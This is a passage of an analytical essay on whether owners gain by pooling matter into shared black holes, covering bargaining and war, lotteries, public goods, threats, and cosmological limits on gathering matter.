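*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes, calculates how often this kind of uncertainty would lead to war. One nation decides how much territory to seize without knowing how much a war would cost its rival. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the rival gives in, but makes the rival more likely to fight. If all possible costs and odds are equally likely, war breaks out 21 per cent of the time. If the nations also keep their estimates of their own chances secret, the figure rises to 34 per cent. Both percentages depend on the assumed range of costs. The model assumes that both nations are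 indifferent to risk, so a taste for gambling does not explain the wars.

The other obstacle Fearon identifies is that one side may be unable to commit to an agreement. Territory often makes whoever holds it stronger, so a concession now can lead to larger demands later. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One reason was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War.

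Owners who send their matter to a common hole have the same problem if the matter strengthens whoever controls the hole. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the military odds. Owners who can transfer matter in small amounts and adjust the terms as they go could therefore avoid war.

### When each owner wants everything

Now suppose the superlinear step is in the owners' valuations. Each owner values a fraction x of the total at x², so the whole is worth 1. Each would then value half the total at a quarter and an even chance of the whole at a half. Tomasik gives the example of an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows as the square of its size. This agent would rather have a 50 per cent chance of all the matter within reach than half of it for certain. He thinks such agents are rare but warns that we should be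 careful about the possibility.

An agent can value matter superlinearly without having this preference, because the superlinearity may come entirely from the way matter produces capacity. The table describes two owners who each have one unit of matter, under the square law. In the gamble, a fair draw decides which owner gets the whole capacity of the common hole.

| Value of capacity C | Value of matter m | Apart | Gamble on everything | Pool and split |
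|---|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.5 | m | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| C^0.75 | m^1.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| C | m² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C^1.5 | m³ | 1 | 4 | 2.83 |

Owners in the second row value matter superlinearly, so they would gamble for all of it if the only alternative were keeping their own. But they prefer splitting the output of a common hole to gambling. Only owners who value capacity itself superlinearly, as in the last row, prefer the gamble to an even split.

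For these owners, there may be no bargain that both sides would accept. In Fearon's model, side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the value of complete victory. If both value their shares linearly, A accepts any share above p − c_A, and B accepts any division that leaves A less than p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, some division always satisfies both sides.

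If each side instead values a share x at x², has an even chance of winning everything, and loses 0.1 in value by fighting, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. To do as well by sharing, each side needs at least √0.4, or about 63 per cent. Together they need about 126 per cent of the total, so no division prevents the war.

Mildly superlinear valuations may leave room for a peaceful settlement. In the lecture notes' example, one nation has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, the other has a 60 per cent chance, and war costs each 0.2. If both value a share x at x^1.5, they demand at least 34 and 54 per cent, which total less than 100, so a range of settlements is acceptable to both. If they value it at x², they demand at least 45 and 63 per cent, and no split satisfies both.

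At even odds, if both sides value a share x at x^ρ and have the same war cost c, no division is acceptable to both when

c < 1/2 − 2^(−ρ)

| Exponent of the valuation, ρ | War cost below which no division works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 |

Fearon doubts that many leaders have wanted to gamble in this way, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, willing to accept a series of bets whose expected result is the loss of the state. The comparison applies less well to a single contest for all the matter within reach, because the winner would have nobody left to gamble with.

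### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Two owners who both want everything can hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting. In the example with even odds, each gets an expected value of 0.5 from the lottery and 0.4 from the war. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families, and so avoided damaging internal wars.

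The lottery becomes even more attractive when there are many owners. Suppose 1,024 owners have equal shares, and each values a share in proportion to the square of its size. An equal division gives each owner about a millionth of the maximum value. If they instead pair off and toss coins for each other's holdings, and the winners of each round do the same, one owner has everything after ten rounds. Each owner starts with a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning everything, so the lottery is worth 1,024 times as much to each as the equal division.

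The loser of the lottery has to hand over everything. If it still controls its half of the matter when it learns the result, it can keep its promise and get nothing, or fight and expect 0.4. Both owners know this in advance, so neither has much reason to trust the lottery unless somebody else holds the matter or can enforce the result.

One solution is to play for small stakes. Suppose the owners toss a coin for 1 per cent of the total, move that amount, and repeat until one of them has everything. This takes an average of 2,500 tosses from an even start. An owner whose current share is x has a chance x of eventually winning the whole, so continuing is worth x to it. If its chance of winning a war also equals its current share, fighting is worth x minus the cost of war. An owner who loses a toss therefore does better to pay the 1 per cent than to fight, as long as war would cost it more than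 that. Until it is nearly ruined, paying is also better than stopping the game and keeping x, which is worth only x². (This calculation assumes that military strength really does follow current holdings, and that neither side can hide matter.)

The stakes must come from one continuing game. If the owners divided the matter into a hundred parcels and tossed a coin for each parcel, each owner would probably end up with about half. The expected value to each would be 0.2525, barely more than from an even split.

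Owners with different attitudes to risk can do better than either a plain split or a plain lottery. Suppose Alice values a share at its square and Bob values a share at its square root. An even split is worth 0.25 to Alice and 0.71 to Bob. They could instead toss a coin, with Bob getting everything on heads, and Alice getting three quarters and Bob one quarter on tails. This is worth 0.28 to Alice and 0.75 to Bob, so both prefer it to the even split. Alice gets a chance of a large holding, and Bob is certain of at least a quarter.

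Some proposed agreements would not benefit agents like Alice. A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum post about attitudes to risk, describes an AI that will either control its whole universe or get nothing. AIs in different universes might agree that each winner will spend some of its resources on the values of those that lost. This would reduce the risk for all of them, but an AI with superlinear values wants more risk. It would decline to take part because it already faces an all-or-nothing outcome, which is the riskiest distribution possible for a given average.

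### What linear owners can trade

An owner with linear values is indifferent between half of everything and an even chance of the whole, so it would share to avoid losses from fighting but not merely to reduce risk. Tomasik suggests treating an owner with a chance p of winning everything as if it already controlled a fraction p of the resources, so that it can trade with the others as in an ordinary market.

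In his example, one group wants stars to power simulations of happy lives, and another wants planets containing iron and carbon to make paperclips. Suppose the first group values all the stars at 80 and all the planets at 20, while the second has the opposite values. A fight for everything at even odds is worth 50 to each group. If the first group takes the stars and the second takes the planets, each gets 80.

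Such gains disappear if both groups want the same resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought therefore expects little trade between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future, because the best use of matter on one view will probably be nearly worthless on the other. The exception is a *hybrid good*, which satisfies both views. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might together create people who are both very blissful and very wise.

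Views that seem similar can be especially hard to combine. Forethought describes two people who both think worship is important but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both at once, so neither has much to offer the other. Either would probably gain more by trading with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

Even a perfect hybrid good offers only modest gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) notes that if two people with linear values each own a galaxy, a good that was ideal for both would only double what each of them has. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, and such a good is unlikely to exist. But under the square law, a hundred equal owners could each get a hundred times as much capacity from a common hole as they would alone, whatever they used it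 for.

### Goods that many owners value

Linear owners can gain far more if they all place some value on the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good.

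If each person decides alone, everyone runs simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each loses one galaxy of simulations and gains a million galaxies of the shared good. Even if each person values a galaxy of the shared good only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations, they gain a thousand times the value they gave up. Forethought calls the shared good a *moral public good*, because people value its existence for moral reasons, whether or not they helped provide it or benefit personally.

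The total gain also follows a square law. With N people and N galaxies, each person values the result at N/1,000, so their values add up to N²/1,000, provided there is some way to compare one person's values with another's. The total grows quadratically because one unit of the good counts for everybody, much as one design can serve every factory. This growth requires no black hole, and a galaxy produces the same amount of the good wherever it is.

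This kind of sharing also removes the reason to gamble. If two agents both think a brain's value grows as the square of its size, and neither cares who builds it, they can pool their matter to build one large brain and both get the full M² for certain. The lottery appealed to the earlier pair only because each wanted something the other did not.

Forethought gives a more detailed example with $100 trillion of wealth. A person who spends x dollars on basic needs and y dollars on simulations of themselves gets √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g of value, where g is total spending on the shared good in dollars.

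| Who controls the wealth | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If ten billion people agree to match one another's contributions, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to the giver, twice the value of a dollar spent on simulations. With fewer than five billion people, a dollar given would be worth less than a dollar spent on simulations, and nobody would want the agreement.

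The gains are much harder to secure than those from a common hole. Owners of a hole can refuse to share its output with anyone who contributed nothing, but nobody can prevent a person from valuing a flourishing civilization that others created. In the million-person example, a person who contributes a galaxy gives up 1 unit of value and gains 0.001, however many others contribute. Each person therefore prefers to run simulations while everyone else contributes.

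If owners could combine their galaxies in a common hole and make the shared good from its capacity, this dilemma would turn into a stag hunt. Suppose j galaxies produce j² units of the good. Adding another galaxy produces 2j + 1 more units, worth (2j + 1)/1,000 to its owner. Once at least 500 others have contributed, this is more than the 1 unit of value the owner gives up. So 500 people could make it worthwhile for the other 999,500 to join. However, real galaxies may be too far apart to combine.

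Forethought thinks taxation is the most proven way to fund such goods, so it favours a government with widely distributed power over both a dictator and millions of independent states. It is less hopeful about voluntary contracts than it was at first, partly because people might deliberately change their values so that they no longer cared about the good and had no reason to pay.

It also considers *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. On this view, someone who runs simulations should expect similar agents to run them too, so they cannot rely on others to do it for them. But the method works only for agents who accept this reasoning and believe that enough others reason the same way.

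People may also spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, as many seem to do today, even when cooperation makes those goods effectively cheaper. Or they may cooperate within a smaller group to fund something less widely valued. In an example from Forethought, a billion nationalists each value a dollar spent on their nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on something all ten billion people value. They do better by cooperating with one another than with everyone, because the wider group is only ten times as large.

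### Threats

Unlike a trade, which benefits both sides, a threat leaves its target worse off than if the two sides had never met, whether or not the target gives in. One side gets concessions by committing itself to do something the other side considers terrible if the target refuses. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because publicity might make threats more likely.

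If bad things weigh much more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, executed threats could cancel most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose much of what they own to people with fewer scruples. Forethought is unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that prevented this.

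Cooperation can make a group more vulnerable to threats and attacks. People who fund a shared good have a common value that somebody can threaten. Forethought expects them to remain better off overall by their own standards, but this might not hold for people who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes. Under the square law, pooling also raises the damage that an attacker can do. Destroying 1 unit of matter out of 1,000 intended for a common hole removes 1,999 units of capacity instead of 1.

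### When more resources make someone worse off

An impartial authority might try to avoid both conquest and lotteries by dividing resources to maximise total value. With superlinear valuations, this rule can give some owners a reason to oppose growth. Suppose Alice values x units at x²/10 and Bob values x units at x. Any split produces less total value than giving everything to whoever values the whole more, so the rule gives that person everything. Bob receives everything when the total is below 10 units, but Alice does when it is above 10, so Bob has a reason to oppose growth past that point.

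| Units available | Value if Alice gets all | Value if Bob gets all | Bob's holding under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 12.1 | 11 | 0 |

Bob lost everything he had because of two extra units, so he would hide or destroy them before the authority made its decision if he could. The rule also gives Alice a reason to exaggerate how much she values a large holding.

A division rule is *resource-monotonic* if nobody loses when there is more to divide. Equalizing Alice's and Bob's values is resource-monotonic. With 9 units, Alice gets 5.7 and Bob gets 3.3, and with 11 units, they get 6.6 and 4.4. But this rule requires a common unit of value, and it gives Alice a reason to understate how much she enjoys what she has. Proportional shares of a common hole require no such unit and are also resource-monotonic, since new matter raises every existing owner's share.

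## How much of the argument survives at astronomical scale?

Under the square law, owners gain by putting their matter in one place, but the calculations so far mostly leave out transport. Moving matter across a galaxy takes energy and time, and over much larger distances cosmic expansion eventually makes it impossible.

### Moving matter

A mass moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of γ − 1 times its rest energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A ship that carries its own fuel uses more energy than this, because its exhaust also carries energy away. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in the best case, where the exhaust leaves at the speed of light, the share of the starting mass that remains at speed v is √((1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)). Stopping at the destination multiplies this share by the same factor again.

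| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, as a share of rest energy | Mass left after speeding up | Mass left after stopping | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 10 million years |
| 10% | 0.5% | 90.5% | 81.8% | 1 million years |
| 50% | 15.5% | 57.7% | 33.3% | 200,000 years |

Suppose two owners have 1 unit of matter each, and one ships its matter to the other. If a fraction f arrives, their combined black hole has a capacity of (1 + f)², compared with a total of 2 if they stay apart. Shipping therefore increases their total capacity only if more than 41 per cent arrives. If the matter travels at 10 per cent of light speed, the capacity is 3.31. At 50 per cent it is 1.78, less than if they had stayed apart. With the exponent of 5/4 estimated earlier for owners with a deadline, at least 74 per cent has to arrive, and shipping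 at 10 per cent of light speed increases their capacity by only 6 per cent.

Small owners near a large hole can tolerate much heavier losses. Under the square law, an owner with 1 unit who ships it to a hole of 1,000 units gains even if only 1/1,900 of it arrives.

Within a galaxy, owners can travel slowly because gravity holds the stars together. Gravity will also bring some resources closer together. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the rest of the universe is out of reach, and the dwarf galaxies around them will have joined within about 450 billion years. Patient owners within our group of galaxies can therefore keep most of the gain from pooling, even after using some resources for transport.

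### What expansion separates

Beyond that group, waiting becomes a disadvantage because dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, is accelerating the expansion of the universe. In the standard cosmological model, its density never changes, and the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to travel from our Local Group to its nearest neighbour. Other estimates range from 100 to 175 billion years. Anyone still here will then be able to reach only 55 galaxies, out of the 20 billion now within reach.

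A black hole cannot take in matter from a region that has become unreachable. If isolated regions have masses m₁, m₂ and so on, their total capacity is m₁^p + m₂^p + …, so doubling the number of similar regions doubles the capacity. Returns are therefore superlinear only up to the largest stock that can stay together, and linear after that.

The square law would nevertheless make the largest regions far more important than the rest. The Virgo cluster has around 1,000 galaxies. If there were one cluster of that size and 10,000 similar galaxies, each isolated from all the others, the cluster would have 9 per cent of the combined matter but 99 per cent of the combined capacity.

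This strengthens a proposal in Loeb's *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018). Loeb expects advanced civilizations to migrate to rich clusters because these are the largest stores of matter that gravity holds together against cosmic expansion. Migrants would have to leave most of their matter behind. But if the residents of a 1,000-galaxy cluster shared the returns from a common black hole in proportion to the mass each contributed, the owner of one galaxy would break even by arriving with a thousandth of its mass.

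A civilization could instead gather distant matter before the expansion of the universe puts it out of reach. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, imagines a civilization that encloses distant stars and uses their own light to push them inwards. If it could convert all the energy in a Sun-like star's light into motion, the star would reach about 1.2 per cent of light speed in a billion years. A simple mirror would achieve only 0.007 per cent, so the civilization would have to expel some of the star's mass as propellant. Very low-mass stars are too dim to overcome the expansion, and high-mass ones burn out on the way, so Hooper favours stars of between 0.2 and 1 solar mass. A civilization that started now could collect them from as far as about 160 million light-years away if it could travel at 10 per cent of light speed, or 65 million at 1 per cent. In the faster case, our group of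 galaxies would have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise.

Loeb objects that nobody knows how to move stars and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. The short lifetime matters less to owners who want the stars' mass for a shared black hole, because a dying Sun-like star sheds only roughly half of its mass as gas and the remnant keeps the rest.

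Sandberg and colleagues consider gathering matter on the largest possible scale. Colonists travel outwards at nearly the speed of light and send each region's matter back fast enough to overcome the expansion of the universe. More distant matter has to travel faster, so more of it is used as fuel. About 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster would arrive, or 7.7 per cent of the mass that Sandberg and colleagues count as reachable, but much of the rest is too far away to send back. Their formula implies that about 42 per cent of the matter close enough to return would arrive.

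Whether such a project is worthwhile depends on the exponent. The matter within range amounts to about 6,400 supercluster masses. Suppose the alternative is to leave it in 6,400 equal stocks. This assumption favours leaving it, since most superclusters will themselves break up. If returns are linear, gathering the matter destroys 58 per cent of its value. With an exponent of 5/4, gathering roughly triples the value, and under the square law the value increases more than 1,100-fold.

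The calculation also assumes that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies can serve as fuel. These make up 98 per cent of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. Without them, the amount collected falls about a hundredfold, and hauling the remaining matter out of its clusters uses more energy.

### Messages reach farther than matter

Owners who cannot bring their matter together may still exchange designs. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, derives a limit on such exchange from the greatest distance that light leaving today can ever cover, about 16.6 billion light-years. (All distances here are measured at today's scale, with later expansion factored out.) While colonists travel a distance R at a fraction v of light speed, light covers R/v, and each message between them and their home adds another R. They can therefore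 send a message home only if R/v + R is at most 16.6 billion light-years.

The same reasoning limits freight. If cargo returns at the colonists' outbound speed, the round trip uses up 2R/v. Matter can then come back from up to half the distance the colonists could ever reach, which is one eighth of the volume, whatever their speed.

| Speed of colonists and cargo | Settled volume, compared with travel at light speed | Part of it that can send a message home | Part that can send matter home |
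|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 26% | 1.8% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Regions that are closer together could exchange many messages. Olson calculates about 2,770 between the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, counting each direction separately, and around 70 between the Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. The returns to shared knowledge can therefore extend across regions that could never share a black hole, but only until those regions lose contact.

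Sharing the results of computations is less promising. Ord points out that distant galaxies would have to send their results before they became isolated, while the sky was still warm and each joule erased few bits. Several hundred billion years after isolation, the sky would be about a billion times colder. A billion galaxies that computed before isolation might therefore achieve no more than a single galaxy that waited.

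An agent that cares only about its home region gains nothing from matter if nothing can be sent back from it. Olson applies this to a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI with purely local goals collects distant resources to protect a small region and plan for it. Such an AI would have no reason to expand beyond the distance from which it could receive a signal at home, so it would leave up to seven eighths of the reachable volume alone.

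### The final sky and the largest hole

Black holes are useful as entropy sinks while they are colder than the sky, and the sky is cooling. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a hole of a billion solar masses will be warmer than the sky after about 520 billion years. The sky's temperature halves every 12 billion years, however, which puts the date nearer 660 billion. Pooling black holes delays this only slightly, because doubling a hole's mass halves its temperature, and the sky cools by the same factor in another 12 billion years. A thousand equal owners who combined their holes would gain about 120 billion years.

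The sky will stop cooling at about 2.7 × 10^−30 K. Accelerating expansion surrounds every observer with a cosmological horizon, some 17 billion light-years away, beyond which nothing can return. Like the horizon of a black hole, it gives off faint radiation, which sets the lowest temperature the sky can reach. Gurses gives 2.2 × 10^−30 K, apparently because the higher figure uses today's expansion rate and the lower one uses the slower rate at which expansion will settle.

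The cosmological horizon also limits how large a black hole can grow. As the hole gains mass, its own horizon expands and the cosmological horizon shrinks, until the two meet at a radius of about 10 billion light-years. A hole with no charge or rotation reaches this limit at 4.3 × 10^52 kilograms, or about 2 × 10^22 solar masses. Gurses finds that such a hole can take in at most about 10^122 k of entropy in total, a third of what the cosmological horizon can hold, and that the amount it can still take in falls to zero as it nears its maximum size.

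The square law therefore has an absolute limit, but nobody could build a black hole anywhere near that size. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization expanding at 99 per cent of light speed could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms, about half the maximum, and that less than a hundredth of this would be stars. The gathering project they describe would bring about 4 per cent of the maximum to one place. A black hole of that mass would still follow the square law to within a tenth of a per cent.

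The sky's final temperature is a greater threat to the argument. Gurses notes that an uncharged, non-rotating black hole is never colder than the cosmological horizon, and that even the largest is √3 times as warm. Once the sky has finished cooling, it is therefore a better heat sink than any such hole. Returns are linear for owners who use the sky, so a thousand isolated owners can together erase as many bits as one owner with all their resources. The square law still matters to owners who use up their matter before then, as they might if they sided against waiting in the aestivation dispute. It also matters to owners who cannot work slowly enough to use the cold sky, since a radiator approaches the final temperature only as its power falls to zero.

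### If dark energy fades

Dai added the caveat in 2009 that in an open universe without dark energy, which expands forever without accelerating, the background temperature would fall towards zero and negentropy would be essentially infinite. An owner with a small stock could then erase any number of bits by waiting long enough, and would not need to pool it with others.

How closely our universe resembles this depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion will keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies will be reachable. There is no such limit if w is above −1/3. If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

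Recent observations have made it less certain that dark energy is constant. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas adds evidence that it changes over time. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. However, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that an earlier signal of weakening dark energy came from combining several data sets, and that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

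Pooling across great distances would be possible only if dark energy weakened so much that acceleration stopped for good. Distant groups would then stay within reach, but Ord doubts that a civilization would gain unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived, and other civilizations would eventually claim the rest. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. The sky would then grow warmer again, and every owner would have a limited time to use its resources.

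### Delay and division

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every moment of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that utilitarians should care far more about avoiding extinction than about speed. Dai thought calculations like Bostrom's understated how much life the universe can support, because they leave out the square law. He expected this to have ethical implications but was not yet sure what they were.

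The understatement could be vast, since a black hole made from 100 billion solar masses could take in about 2 × 10^18 times as many bits as its builders could erase by radiating the same energy into today's sky. But all of the matter would have to go into one hole, and a civilization that waited until the sky reached its final temperature would do better still without pooling. The square law more distinctively changes how much is lost through one kind of mistake compared with another.

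If a civilization loses a fraction x of matter that it would otherwise have pooled, its value falls to (1 − x)^p of what it would have been, a loss of about px for small x. Delay causes such losses slowly. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A civilization that waits 10 million years therefore loses 0.2 per cent of the matter, which reduces the value by 0.25 per cent at p = 5/4 and 0.4 per cent at p = 2. Even these figures are too high for galaxies near the edge of our reach, because they would have ended up isolated anyway, and losing a fraction x of the matter in this way reduces the value only by the same fraction.

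Suppose the civilization keeps all its matter but splits it into k equal parts that never combine. Pooling k equal stocks multiplies their total yield by k^(p−1), so keeping them apart leaves k^(1−p) of the value they would have if pooled. The table compares this loss with the loss from delay, assuming that all the matter lost through delay would have joined the common stock.

| Equal parts | Value left at p = 5/4 | Delay that costs as much | Value left at p = 2 | Delay that costs as much |
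|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 0.8 billion years | 50% | 2 billion years |
| 10 | 56% | 2.5 billion years | 10% | 6.5 billion years |
| 1,000 | 18% | 8 billion years | 0.1% | 20 billion years |

Division therefore loses far more value than any delay that people are likely to face. If the owners would otherwise split into a thousand parts, waiting a million years for an agreement loses at most 0.04 per cent of the value under the square law. The wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of pooling by more than about 0.04 percentage points. But all the owners have to wait, because anyone who left early would gain an advantage in the competition at the frontier.

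Superlinear returns slightly weaken Bostrom's case for patience. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures, the expansion of the universe removes 1 per cent of the reachable volume in 50 million years, so with linear returns a civilization should be willing to wait about that long for the same reduction in risk. Under the square law it should be willing to wait only about 25 million years, which is still far longer than any delay now expected.

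### Physical and political divisions

Matter can return from at most an eighth of the reachable volume, or around 2 billion galaxies, so all 20 billion could never have been gathered into a single stock. Under the square law, a black hole containing an eighth of the matter would have 1/64 of the capacity of one containing all of it. The other 98 per cent of the capacity is not waste, because no agreement between owners could have secured it.

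Within a galaxy or a bound group, the divisions between owners are political. Owners there can exchange messages indefinitely, and they can move matter slowly enough to lose only a few per cent of it. If a thousand of them keep separate black holes, the cause is distrust, disputed ownership or a wish for independence. They can still decide to pool their matter while it remains unused, but much of the opportunity to gain from pooling is gone once each has built and filled its own hole.

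If neighbouring groups of galaxies stay politically divided for long enough, the expansion of the universe will put them out of each other's reach. A civilization limited to 2 per cent of light speed would lose access to everything outside the Local Group in about 80 billion years, compared with 150 billion for light, and would lose the more distant groups much sooner. Agreements to combine matter from different groups are therefore more urgent than agreements within a single group.

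Separation also has advantages. Ord notes that once regions are isolated, a disaster in one can no longer spread to the others. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilization worried about invasion would value the growing gaps. But safety has to improve a great deal to make up for lost scale. If owners care about expected capacity, then at p = 5/4 a thousand separate stocks are better than a common one only if the common stock's chance of surviving is less than 18 per cent of each separate stock's chance. At p = 2, it must be less than 0.1 per cent.
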